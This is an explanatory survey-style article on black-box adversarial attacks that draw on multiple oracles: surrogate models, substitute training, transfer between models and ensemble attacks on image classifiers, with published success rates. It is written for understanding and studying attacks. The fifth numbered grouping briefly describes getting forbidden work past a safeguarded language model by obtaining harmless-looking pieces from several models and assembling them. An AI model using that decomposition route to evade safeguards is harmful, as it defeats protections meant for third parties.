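# Adversarial attacks on machine learning models that exploit multiple oracles

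## What is an oracle, and how can an attacker use several?

An adversarial attack on a machine learning model is a deliberate change to an input that makes the model give a wrong or forbidden output. Researchers developed most of the theory on image classifiers, programs that take the pixel values of a picture and return one of a fixed set of classes. In the simplest case, the attacker has a copy of the program and can study it directly. More often, the program runs on a company's server, and the attacker can only send pictures and read the replies. Attackers then turn to other sources of answers, such as similar models they can download, a checker that accepts or rejects altered pictures, or a second company's service. The security literature calls such a source an oracle.

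### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The US standards body NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that stays similar to the original, by some measure of distance, but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. One possible target is a classifier that reads traffic signs for a car. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two photographs of a stop sign that look the same to a person. One is unaltered, but the other contains a precise pattern of small changes that made a neural network classify it as a yield sign. The idea is older than deep learning, and NIST traces demonstrations against spam filters back to 2004.

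Changes to the picture must be measured and limited, because an attacker who may change everything can send a picture of a different sign. If x is the original picture and δ is the change, the result is x + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in some stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that differ. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of how much knowledge attack papers grant the attacker, quotes typical ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 for handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 8 for small colour photographs with values from 0 to 255, which lets each value move by about 3% of the range. Another attack in the survey could change 1,024 pixels by any amount but had to leave the rest unchanged. These budgets can't be converted into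 one another, which is one reason why success rates from different papers are hard to compare. All of the norms also only approximate how different two pictures look to a person, which nobody knows how to express as a formula.

An untargeted attack on the stop sign succeeds if the classifier returns anything except "stop". A targeted attack must produce a specific wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "yield". The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack reaches its goal, and it overstates how well attacks work on inaccurate models. Fenaux and Kerschbaum describe an attack with a success rate of 45.4% on a network that already misclassified about 24% of unaltered pictures. They propose subtracting the square of the network's original error rate from the square of the attack success rate, which gives this attack a score of 0.149 on a scale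 from −1 to 1. Most papers still report the plain success rate.

### What the attacker can see

White-box access means access to the model's parameters, the numbers that training has fixed, and so also to its gradients. With the parameters in hand the attacker can compute, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering its value increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent, a standard white-box attack, repeats this calculation and follows it:

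x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)) )

Here θ is the parameters, y is the correct class and L is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The attacker changes every pixel by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss, and the operation Π brings the picture back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

An attacker with black-box access doesn't know θ, so they can't evaluate this formula. They can only make queries, each of which consists of sending one input to the target model (the model the attacker wants to fool) and receiving an answer. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind because they need only the system's normal interface. It also recognises a grey area between white-box and black-box access, such as when an attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

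Oracles differ in how much information they return. Suppose the sign classifier assigns a picture 0.60 for "stop", 0.35 for "yield" and 0.05 for "speed limit". A score oracle returns all three numbers. A label oracle returns only "stop", the class with the highest score (argmax M(x), where M(x) is the list of scores). Now the attacker changes a few pixels and the scores become 0.54, 0.41 and 0.05. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the change was a step towards "yield" and can take another, while one who sees only labels gets "stop" both times and learns very little. Papernot, Jha and colleagues chose the harder, label-only setting on the grounds that real attackers see labels more often than probabilities.

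### Where the word comes from

In cryptography, an oracle is a system that answers an attacker's queries without revealing its secret, typically a key. In 2016, Papernot, Jha and colleagues described an attacker who could observe a target model's labels for chosen inputs "in a manner analog to a cryptographic oracle". *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey from the same year, describes the oracle as a common threat model borrowed from cryptography. By 2019 the term was established enough that a NIST draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), made "Oracle Attacks" a separate class, covering attempts to extract a model's parameters or learn about its training data. NIST withdrew that draft in 2023, and its 2025 taxonomy calls the same capability "query access".

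So far, "the oracle" has meant a single target. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), a study of how to copy models through their answers, uses the word in the same way. Attacks with several sources need a broader definition, in which an oracle is anything that returns an answer about an input the attacker chooses, without showing how it computed the answer. A surrogate, a model that the attacker holds in full and uses as a stand-in for the target, does not strictly fit this definition because the attacker can look inside it. Fenaux and Kerschbaum extend the word to cover parameters too, and their usage is more convenient for comparing sources.

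### Five ways of using several oracles

How much an attacker gains from another source depends on what information it provides. For example, a second copy of the same sign classifier adds nothing. The useful combinations fall into five groups.

1. Several surrogates against one target. The attacker collects a number of sign classifiers, makes a picture that fools all of them, and sends it to the target in the hope that it will transfer, which means succeed on a model other than the one it was made on. A set of models used together like this is an ensemble. The target need not answer a single query while the attacker prepares the picture.

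2. Surrogates together with the target's answers, a hybrid attack. Papernot, Jha and colleagues had the target label pictures that they had generated themselves, trained a model of their own on those labels (a surrogate made in this way is a substitute), and then ran a white-box attack on the substitute. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting pictures. NIST describes the queries in this work as score-based, but the attackers had only labels, which makes the result more striking.

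3. One input that must fool several targets. A car maker might run three sign classifiers and brake if any one of them reports a stop sign, so that the same altered picture has to get past all three. NIST mentions a commercial detector of phishing pages that combines several models, each looking at a different aspect of the page image. It is a looser example, because the detector merges their findings and an attacker may not need to beat every member. The people who evaded it in practice mostly cropped, masked or blurred their images and did no optimisation at all.

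4. Two oracles that answer different questions. The sign classifier reports what a picture shows. A separate checker reports whether the picture looks tampered with. In the attack game that Fenaux and Kerschbaum define, the attacker holds a version of such a checker, tests each candidate against it and submits one only once it passes. The defender then runs the real checker before the classifier sees anything, and an input that the checker flags counts as a failed attack, whatever the classifier would have made of it. The attacker's version may be a poor copy of the defender's.

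5. Several models that each supply part of a result. Here the sign classifier stops being a useful example. Think of a person who wants a piece of work that a safeguarded language model would refuse to do, and who gets harmless-looking portions of it from different models. No single input need be adversarial and no single answer need be wrong. The forbidden output exists only after someone has put the parts together.

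The groups can overlap. For example, an attacker who trains an ensemble of substitutes on a target's labels and checks the result for tampering before sending it uses three of the five. The groups also differ in how an additional oracle affects the difficulty of the attack. An additional surrogate may help, and the attacker can ignore it if it doesn't, whereas an additional target makes the attack harder.

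### A formal account: domination and combination

Fenaux and Kerschbaum offer the clearest way of saying when a second source adds anything. Their basic object is the information extraction oracle, a function O from bit strings to bit strings that takes a query and returns information. It can have a state, such as the number of queries left. The definition is deliberately loose, because the two authors consider it too hard to measure amounts of information and prefer to compare sources directly. For a target M they define, among others:

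- O_M, which returns the parameters of M (white-box access);
- O_S, which returns the scores M(x);
- O_L, which returns the label argmax M(x);
- O_A, which returns the architecture of M, the layout of its layers without the trained numbers.

Similar oracles cover the training data, the training procedure and any defence. One oracle dominates another if an efficient algorithm can compute the second oracle's answer from the first's for every input. "Efficient" means randomised and polynomial-time, as is usual in cryptography. Under a separate rule for partial knowledge, an oracle that names the exact architecture dominates one that returns a list of candidates that includes the right one.

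In the standard example, the score oracle O_S dominates the label oracle O_L because anyone given the scores 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 can pick the largest and output its label, "stop". To show that labels do not dominate scores, Fenaux and Kerschbaum imagine two models that agree everywhere except on one picture, where their scores differ but the top class is the same. Labels alone cannot distinguish the two models, so no algorithm can recover the scores from the label. Similarly, the parameters dominate scores and architecture together. An attacker with the parameters can run the model and obtain both, but for a non-linear model, infinitely many parameter settings may fit any finite set of answers.

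Many pairs of oracles stand in neither relation. For those the framework defines a combined oracle, which returns both answers side by side:

O_A&B(x) = [O_A(x), O_B(x)]

The definition requires that neither oracle dominates the other because a dominated oracle gives the attacker no new information. For example, an attacker who already has the scores learns nothing more from the labels.

Now suppose that the attacker has downloaded a different sign classifier N, with all its parameters, and can also ask the target M for labels. Fenaux and Kerschbaum do not work through this case, but their definitions imply that neither source dominates the other, and that the combined oracle returns the parameters of N together with M's label for x. The attacker can compute N's output for any picture from its parameters, but this doesn't determine M's label, since M might be any of many classifiers that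 disagree with N somewhere. Nor does M's label for a picture reveal the parameters of N. Hybrid attacks use both sources. The attacker can compute gradients on N, which M's labels do not supply directly, and can query M to check whether a picture fools it, which N cannot guarantee.

The framework is useful in practice because most papers don't state where the surrogate comes from. It usually comes from training data and a training procedure close to the target's own. Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 recent papers, narrowed them to twenty and compared the published results of nine. They complain that most of the transfer attacks whose results they studied use the target's training function, and that the papers rely on this without stating it as an assumption. An attack that "needs no access to the target" may therefore need a lot of knowledge about how the target was built.

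### What the framework leaves out

Domination describes what an attacker could compute and does not rank attacks by how well they work. On undefended classifiers of ImageNet photographs, the survey lists a success rate of 99.49% for an attack that used only labels, 98.5% for one that used scores and 97.1% for one that had the parameters. These rates run opposite to the order of the oracles. The attacks used different norms and every rate is close to 100%, so the figures don't show that labels are better than parameters, only that labels, the weakest of these oracles, can be enough against an undefended model.

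The framework also doesn't measure how much a combination adds. A sign classifier trained on random labels is formally incomparable with the target's labels, so holding both counts as a gain even though the classifier is useless. Two good surrogates trained on the same pictures are also incomparable, even if they make nearly all the same mistakes and the second adds almost nothing. Domination compares only single answers, so it misses what an attacker can learn by pooling them. An attacker who requests labels for many slightly different pictures can estimate a gradient that no single label contains.

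The largest omission is the time, money and risk of detection that each answer involves. The state of an oracle can record that 500 queries remain, but this limit doesn't show what each query requires of the attacker. The proof that scores dominate labels assumes one score query for every label query, so the order can't settle whether ten score answers are better than 100,000 labels. In a real attack, a gradient from a surrogate takes only a moment of the attacker's own computing time, while the target may charge a fee for an answer. Querying the target also leaves a trace with the defender, and Papernot, Jha and colleagues warned that a large number of queries makes an attack easy to detect. The attacker can't query every possible input anyway, because a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions.

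Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues argue that black-box attacks should be compared by how much information each answer carries and how many answers the attack uses. They cite an earlier analysis by Lowd and Meek, who asked whether an attacker can find the smallest change that gets a malicious input past a filter using only a polynomial number of queries. The attacker can do this when features vary continuously, as pixel brightness roughly does, but the problem is NP-hard when features are discrete, such as the presence or absence of a word. NP-hard means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

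## Why does an input that fools one model often fool another?

An attack prepared on a surrogate model is only useful if it transfers to the target. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), which describes a contest involving image classifiers, reports that anywhere from a few per cent to almost 100% of adversarial images transfer, depending on the two models and the data. A good explanation of transfer has to account for why some images fail to transfer as well as why others succeed.

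### Training a substitute

Using the target's labels spared Papernot, Jha and colleagues from collecting a large labelled training set for their substitute. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a small set of suitable inputs, for example ten pictures of each handwritten digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task. For pictures this is usually a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters.
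3. Send every new picture in the set to the target and record its label.
4. Train the substitute on these labels.
5. Make a slightly altered copy of each picture, add the copies to the set and go back to step 3.

The fifth step determines how much each query teaches the attacker. If S is the current set, F the substitute and O(x) the target's label for x, the next set is

S ∪ { x + λ · sign(J(x)) : x in S }

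where J(x) lists, for every pixel, how fast F's score for the label O(x) changes when that pixel changes. Each copy therefore differs from its original in the direction in which the substitute's output is most sensitive, and the target's label for the copy shows whether the target behaves in the same way there. The step λ was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Papernot, Jha and colleagues also tried random noise as a source of new pictures, but substitutes trained on it failed to learn.

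The set doubles in every round, so 100 initial pictures require 800 queries after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. Adding only 400 randomly chosen copies per round after the third reduces the ten-round total to 3,600. A model trained with this sampling and a step that periodically changes sign agreed with a neural-network target on 82.90% of test digits, compared with 78.01% for the original procedure.

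The substitute doesn't have to be a good classifier. In one of the attacks on MetaMind's service, the researchers started with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. Their substitute classified only 67.00% of test digits correctly, compared with 94.97% for the target, but 78.72% of the adversarial digits made on it still fooled the target. (The figure of 84.24% comes from a substitute that started from real test images.) Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of black-box attacks, describe this attacker as having part of the target's training data, which overstates what the attack required.

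The substitute's architecture mattered somewhat more than Papernot, Jha and colleagues suggest when they call its effect limited. In one comparison, transfer rates ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and the three substitutes without convolutional layers had the lowest rates.

### Transfer between different kinds of model

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, asked whether transfer occurs only in neural networks. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and five kinds of classifier: neural networks; logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixel values; support vector machines, which fit the boundary with the widest gap between classes; decision trees, which apply a series of thresholds; and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training picture.

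Five models of each kind were trained on separate sets of 10,000 digits, with no images in common. Adversarial digits made using one logistic regression model fooled the other logistic regression models more than 94% of the time. Between neural networks, the rate was at least 49%. The three remaining kinds were somewhat more resistant.

Adversarial examples also transferred between different kinds of model. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the digits made to fool a logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The neural network was the most resistant target, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the source model. Some of this spread comes from the experimental set-up, because the attack on decision trees changed the pictures far less than the other attacks did (an average of 1.05% against 11.5%), so examples made on trees were less likely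 to fool other models.

The same researchers then attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the digits produced with a logistic-regression substitute after 800 queries, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. With a neural-network substitute and the same number of queries, the rates were 87.44% and 84.50%. Amazon's documentation later turned out to describe its model as a logistic regression, which explains why the simpler substitute did better there.

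These numbers are impressive for 2016, but the researchers had trained both target models themselves, by uploading MNIST to the two services, and each model already misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits. The limit of ε = 0.3 also let every pixel change by almost a third of its range. The experiment shows that an attacker can succeed without knowing what type of model a service runs, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks on a classifier of detailed photographs under a tight limit.

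### The first-order account

Some simple calculus explains why even a crude surrogate can be enough. Take the sign classifier again, and let m(x) be the target's margin, the score for "stop" minus the highest score of any other class. The target answers "stop" as long as m is positive. For a small change δ,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + δ · ∇m(x)

The attacker wants the last term to be as negative as possible, but can only compute the margin m̂ of the surrogate. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best step against the surrogate has length ε and points directly against the surrogate's gradient:

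δ = −ε ∇m̂(x) / ‖∇m̂(x)‖

Putting this step into the first formula gives

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) − ε ‖∇m(x)‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result for the loss. With the two-class loss they used, which is simply the margin with its sign reversed, the two versions are equivalent. The length of the surrogate's gradient has dropped out, so the surrogate only has to get the direction roughly right.

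The surrogate's gradient only has to point in roughly the same direction as the target's. Suppose that the margin is 1, the target's gradient has norm 4 and ε = 1. If θ is the angle between the two gradients, the margin reaches zero when 4 cos θ = 1, so the attacker needs a cosine of at least 0.25, which allows the surrogate's gradient to be off by about 75 degrees. At that limit, the attacker needs a perturbation four times as large as an attacker with white-box access, who has a cosine of 1 and needs only ε = 0.25.

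A cosine of 0.25 is much larger than chance would produce. In a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/28 in size, and half the time it has the wrong sign. Even with the right sign, a typical random step would need ε = 7 to cross the boundary, which is why random noise rarely fools a classifier.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every pixel by ε according to the sign of the surrogate's gradient. The target's margin falls by ε times the difference between the total size of its gradient over the pixels where the two gradients' signs agree and the total over the pixels where they disagree. Papernot, Jha and colleagues measured this agreement, and for every surrogate they tested, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that its signs were independent of the target's. The agreement was strongest in the middle of the image, where the digit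 is, and surrogates that transferred badly agreed with the target on fewer pixels.

### Gradient size, alignment and complexity

The formula combines the size of the target's gradient with an angle that depends on both models. Demontis and colleagues tested both parts on models that tell 8s from 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, and made no queries. Each kind of model had a complex version and a simpler one, whose complexity was limited by stronger regularisation (a penalty in training that favours smooth functions) or some other means.

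Among the models with computable gradients, simpler targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. The cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients also predicted how close a transfer attack came to the success of a white-box one. Simple models were better surrogates on average. A complex model has an irregular loss surface whose small bumps change with the training data, so an attack that exploits one of these bumps fails on a target that lacks it. Simple surrogates did about as well when trained on only a fifth of the data. The main findings also held on a second task, in which the attacker added harmless features to malicious Android apps to get them past a detector.

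The account has limited practical use for an attacker without access to the target's gradients, who can't measure the cosine in advance. Gradient sizes are comparable only between models trained with the same algorithm. For example, the complex logistic regression had the largest gradients in the digit experiment but wasn't the easiest model to fool. The networks had only two layers of 50 neurons, so the preference for simple surrogates may not carry over to modern image classifiers.

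The linear approximation can also fail. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the formula implies that a transfer attack never beats a white-box attack with the same budget, but Papernot, Jha and colleagues found a case where it did. They trained a target on adversarial examples with ε = 0.15, a defence known as adversarial training, and then attacked it with ε = 0.4. A single step along the target's own gradient fooled it 43.29% of the time, while images made on an undefended substitute fooled it 71.25% of the time. The defence had caused gradient masking, in which the gradient at an input poorly predicts the model's behaviour further away, whereas the substitute still had useful gradients. Training with ε = 0.3 worked much better, reducing the transfer attack's success rate to 10.30%.

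### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Many directions other than the gradient lead across the boundary. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, prove that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions (rounded down, and never more than the number of pixels) can each have a cosine of at least α with a given gradient. In the worked case above, α is 0.25, so there are 16 perpendicular directions that fool the target with the same budget. The more such directions two models have, the more likely some of them coincide.

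Tramèr and colleagues measured how many adversarial directions two models share by constructing perpendicular perturbations on one MNIST network and testing each on another. With two fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole layer before it, about 44 directions per image fooled the first network, and about 25 of these also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the second network 89% of the time. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, still gives 25 as the dimension of the adversarial space on MNIST, but the number depends heavily on the models. Between two convolutional networks, the kind more common for images, only about 2 of 15 directions transferred.

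Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far a picture must move to cross each model's decision boundary, where the model changes its answer. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the picture, so a perturbation that goes a little past the first boundary usually crosses the second. Adversarial training moved the boundary only a little. In the adversarial direction, the average gap between the boundaries of a defended and an undefended network was 0.63, compared with 0.32 between undefended networks. The undefended network's boundary was 1.64 from the picture, so a perturbation of length 5 easily covered both distances.

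### Predictive features that people do not perceive

Aligned gradients and nearby decision boundaries describe how transfer happens, but not why separately trained models resemble each other. The obvious candidate is the training data. Tramèr and colleagues made a perturbation without a surrogate model by shifting images of 3s towards the average 7 and images of 7s towards the average 3. This cut a neural network's accuracy from 99.3% to 43% and a linear model's from 98.2% to 39%. A convolutional network still classified 76% of the images correctly, so this simple shift explains only some of the transfer between models.

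Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose a more general answer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker changes each picture, within the budget, to make y · f(x) as small as possible. Features that are useful but not robustly useful help an ordinary classifier, but an attacker can manipulate them. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage their use.

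To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took ordinary photographs and assigned each a new class, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They added a small perturbation to each photograph that made a standard classifier predict the new class, then trained a new classifier on the perturbed photographs with their new labels. These labels look wrong to a person, but the new classifier achieved good accuracy on unaltered test photographs. It could only have learned to recognise real cats if the perturbations contained patterns that real cats also have. If models trained on similar data learn the same patterns, a perturbation that manipulates these patterns should fool all of them.

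This is the most convincing explanation of why transfer is so common, and it also predicts where transfer should fail. Two models that rely on different features should have different weaknesses, and Tramèr and colleagues had already built such a pair. They first trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and adversarial examples transferred between the two more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels so that they had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The quadratic model can multiply the two pixels and classify the digit by the sign of the product, while a linear model can't use them at all. Both models remained easy to fool, but neither one's adversarial examples worked on the other. The dataset is artificial, and the researchers leave open whether any real one behaves like this. Still, the result disproves the claim that any two accurate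 but fragile models must share their adversarial examples.

Non-robust features are only one cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful features. Non-robust features may also be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports a link between them and the robust features that people can interpret, and uses it to make targeted examples that transfer well.

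### Why targeted attacks transfer less often

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied transfer between large image classifiers. Untargeted examples that transferred were easy to find, but targeted examples made with the methods of the time almost never kept their chosen label on another model. A large proportion of targeted examples kept that label only when the researchers optimised them against an ensemble of models.

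The first-order account helps explain why targeted attacks transfer less often than untargeted ones. Suppose that on the target model, "stop" leads "yield" by 1 and "speed limit" by 3, that the gradient of each gap has norm 4, and that ε = 1. An untargeted attack succeeds if the step has a cosine of 0.25 with the direction that closes the gap to "yield". A targeted attack toward "speed limit" needs a cosine of 0.75 with a different direction, and the score for "speed limit" must also end up above the one for "yield". A surrogate whose gradients match the target model's only loosely will often push the picture out of "stop" but into a class the attacker didn't choose, and a model with a thousand classes has many more such classes.

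The target model's bias toward certain wrong answers adds to the problem. When Papernot, Jha and colleagues increased the maximum perturbation, ε, in their untargeted attack on MetaMind's model, the model came to label most of the adversarial digits as 4 or 8, regardless of the original digit. At ε = 0.25, it classified 89% of the altered 3s as 8s. The attack would usually have worked for someone who wanted those 3s classified as 8s, but almost never for someone who wanted them classified as 1s.

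Targeted transfer can work even when the two models have no classes in common. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) attacked targets whose classes and training data did not overlap with the surrogate's. They steered the image towards those of the surrogate's classes that were closely related to the class they wanted, and showed that the target could be made to output that class. This fits the features account well, since the same pattern can be useful to two models that use different labels for it.

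## How much do additional surrogate models help?

In 2016, Liu and colleagues optimised images against several surrogate models at once, and these images also fooled a black-box image classification system. An attacker who can download one sign classifier can often download twenty, so the benefit of adding the other nineteen is worth knowing.

### Averaging over surrogates

Suppose that the attacker holds T surrogates f₁, …, f_T and wants the target to assign class t to a picture x. The attacker looks for the change δ that minimises the average loss

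(1/T) Σᵢ L(fᵢ(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

An untargeted attack maximises the same average with the correct class in place of t. Either attack can do well on average while failing to fool one of the surrogates. This is acceptable when the surrogates are only stand-ins for the target model, but not when the attacker must fool every model in a known set.

The attacker can also average the surrogates' logits or probabilities instead of their losses. A logit is the raw score a network computes for a class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the loss is computed from the probabilities. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared all three and found that averaging logits worked best across the attack methods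 and sets of surrogates they tried.

A case with two surrogates and two classes shows how much the choice of what to average matters. Suppose surrogate A already gives "yield" a probability of 0.9, while surrogate B gives it only 0.001. Each option produces a weighted sum of two gradients, one for the gap between each surrogate's two logits. With averaged probabilities, each surrogate's weight is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for A and about 0.001 for B, so nearly all the weight goes to the model the attack has already fooled. With averaged losses, the weights are proportional to 1 − p, or 0.1 for A and 0.999 for B, so the attack concentrates on B. Averaged logits give both surrogates the same weight. This explains why averaging probabilities works poorly, but not why averaging logits should work better than averaging losses. For the latter, Dong and colleagues offer only the intuition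 that logits preserve finer detail about each model's output. Their formulas also allow unequal weights, which an attacker who can query the target could set based on its answers.

### Momentum

An attack can overfit to its surrogate. Dong and colleagues crafted adversarial images using one ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, and tested them on another, Inception v4. Images made with many small gradient steps fooled the surrogate 100% of the time but the target only 22.8% of the time, while images made with a single large step fooled the target 28.2% of the time. The small steps had fit the images to a weakness specific to the surrogate.

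Their remedy is to keep a running total g of past gradients and update it at every step:

g ← μ g + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

The attacker then moves each pixel according to the sign of g instead of the sign of the latest gradient. The factor μ controls how quickly old gradients fade, and μ = 0 gives the ordinary attack. Directions that recur accumulate in g, while those that keep reversing cancel out. Momentum raised the success rate on Inception v4 to 48.8% and still fooled the surrogate every time. It helped much less against a network trained partly on adversarial examples from other models, where success rose from 4.1% to 7.8%. The researchers therefore combined momentum with an ensemble, and won both the untargeted and targeted attack events at the NIPS 2017 competition.

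### When the surrogates' gradients conflict

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind the 2016 paper, found a problem with large ensembles in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. When they ran the momentum attack for ten steps with 1 to 30 surrogates, the average gradient shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew. They conjecture that the gradients of ordinarily trained models point in largely random directions and cancel each other out.

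A simplified calculation shows both the benefit and the problem. Let every surrogate's gradient have length 1, and let every pair have the same cosine c. The average of T gradients then has length

√( 1/T + (1 − 1/T) c )

If c is close to zero, the length of the average falls roughly as 1/√T, to about 0.18 for 30 surrogates. But the average also aligns better with the target's gradient than a single surrogate's gradient does. If the target's gradient has cosine c with each surrogate's, its cosine with the average is c divided by this length. For c = 0.25, this cosine rises from 0.25 with one surrogate to 0.38 with four and 0.46 with sixteen, but it can't exceed 0.5. In the earlier example, where the margin was 1 and the target's gradient had norm 4, the attacker needed a budget of ε = 1 with one surrogate. The required budget falls to 0.66 with four surrogates and 0.54 with sixteen, but it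 can't fall below 0.5 however many are added.

A short average gradient is therefore not bad in itself, especially since the momentum rule divides each gradient by its size. The problem arises when the surrogates' gradients conflict so strongly that no small change to the picture improves the average loss. Liu and colleagues call this "complete optimization stagnation", which is too strong, because the momentum attack's success rate still rose as they added surrogates, though less than with methods designed to reduce the conflict.

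One such method is the Common Weakness attack, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*. Let z be the altered picture, and let pᵢ be the nearest picture at which surrogate i's loss reaches a minimum. Around that point,

L(fᵢ(z)) ≈ L(fᵢ(pᵢ)) + ½ (z − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (z − pᵢ)

where Hᵢ, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and measures how sharply the loss curves. The second term is small if z is close to every surrogate's minimum and if the loss is flat there. Chen and colleagues assume that curvature and distance are uncorrelated, which allows them to reduce each one separately.

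To find a flat region, the attacker first takes a small step that makes the loss worse, then computes the gradient at this worse point and uses it to move downhill. To approach all the minima together, the attacker takes a small step on each surrogate in turn instead of one step on their average, and then moves the picture in the direction of the total displacement. The second surrogate's gradient is thus computed at a point that the first has already shifted. With two surrogates, gradients g₁ and g₂ and steps of size β, the displacement averaged over both orders is approximately

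−β (g₁ + g₂) + (β²/2) ∇(g₁ · g₂)

The first term is ordinary descent. The second pushes the image towards points where the two surrogates' gradients agree, so a step that fools one surrogate also helps fool the other. Chen and colleagues tested the method on 31 targets and report that, against the strongest defences, it beat the momentum attack with averaged logits by 30%.

### A fitted law for the number of surrogates

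Most ensemble attacks use fewer than five surrogates. Liu and colleagues tested randomly drawn ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The surrogates were all publicly available image classifiers, ranging from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to recent transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate them to each other. The seven targets had different architectures from the surrogates. Liu and colleagues tried to make the targets classify 100 photographs as a cat, car, ship, deer or bird, with ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. They ran 40 steps of the Common Weakness attack, combined with random changes to the picture's frequency content.

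The results fitted a simple formula:

success rate = α log T + C

Here C is the success rate with one surrogate and α is the slope. If the logarithm has base 2, α is the gain in success rate from each doubling of the ensemble. C varied with the target model, the chosen label and the attack settings. Liu and colleagues claim that, for a given label, α depends only on the target's architecture, but seven targets are limited evidence for this. The success rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of surrogates only for methods that reduce gradient conflict.

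If C = 0.20 and α = 0.10 per doubling, for example, one surrogate gives a success rate of 20%, two give 30%, four give 40%, and 64 give 80%. The first additional surrogate adds as much as the last 32 combined. The formula implies that an attacker needs exponentially more surrogates for steady gains, which is less favourable to the attacker than the exponential convergence Liu and colleagues describe.

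The law must also fail as the success rate approaches 100%. In the illustration, it predicts 100% for 256 surrogates and 110% for 512. In their untargeted experiments, Liu and colleagues had to reduce ε to 2/255 because success rates otherwise quickly reached 100%.

Below the ceiling, the line fits reasonably well. The mean squared errors for the five labels lie between 0.0023 and 0.0040, so the formula's predictions are typically off by 5 or 6 percentage points. With only 100 photographs, chance alone would produce errors of about 5 points around a success rate of 50%. The data therefore fit either a straight line or a curve that bends gently before it reaches the ceiling.

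### What the theorem does and does not support

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem, though it does not derive the fitted law. In the theorem, x* is the altered picture with the lowest average loss over a population of possible classifiers, and x̂ is the picture that is best for the attacker's T surrogates. If the surrogates are independent draws from the population, and x̂ approaches x* as T grows, then the distance between x̂ and x* shrinks as 1/√T and the excess loss of x̂ over x* shrinks as 1/T, so using four times as many surrogates halves the distance and cuts the excess loss to a quarter.

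These rates differ from the fitted law. Under the 1/T rate, each doubling of T halves the remaining excess loss, so the gains shrink, whereas the law gives the same gain in success rate for every doubling. The two results don't contradict each other, because loss and success rate are different quantities, but the theorem doesn't imply the law.

The theorem's conditions do not hold in the experiment. Public classifiers are not independent, since many share an architecture and nearly all were trained on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the theorem as a sign of convergence that is not directly related to their measurements. The proof also assumes that the gradient of the average loss is zero at the best image. This is true at an unconstrained minimum, but an attack usually pushes many pixels to the limit of the budget, where changing them further would still reduce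 the loss.

Even if the theorem's conditions held, 64 surrogates would be far too few for its estimate to be realistic. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the estimated excess loss is about D/(2T), where D is the number of values in the picture and T is the number of surrogates. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so the estimate for 64 surrogates is about 1,176, while the losses in the experiment ranged from 0 to about 10. The attacker would need more than 75,000 surrogates to bring the estimate below 1. The evidence for the law is therefore entirely empirical.

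### Defended classifiers and commercial models

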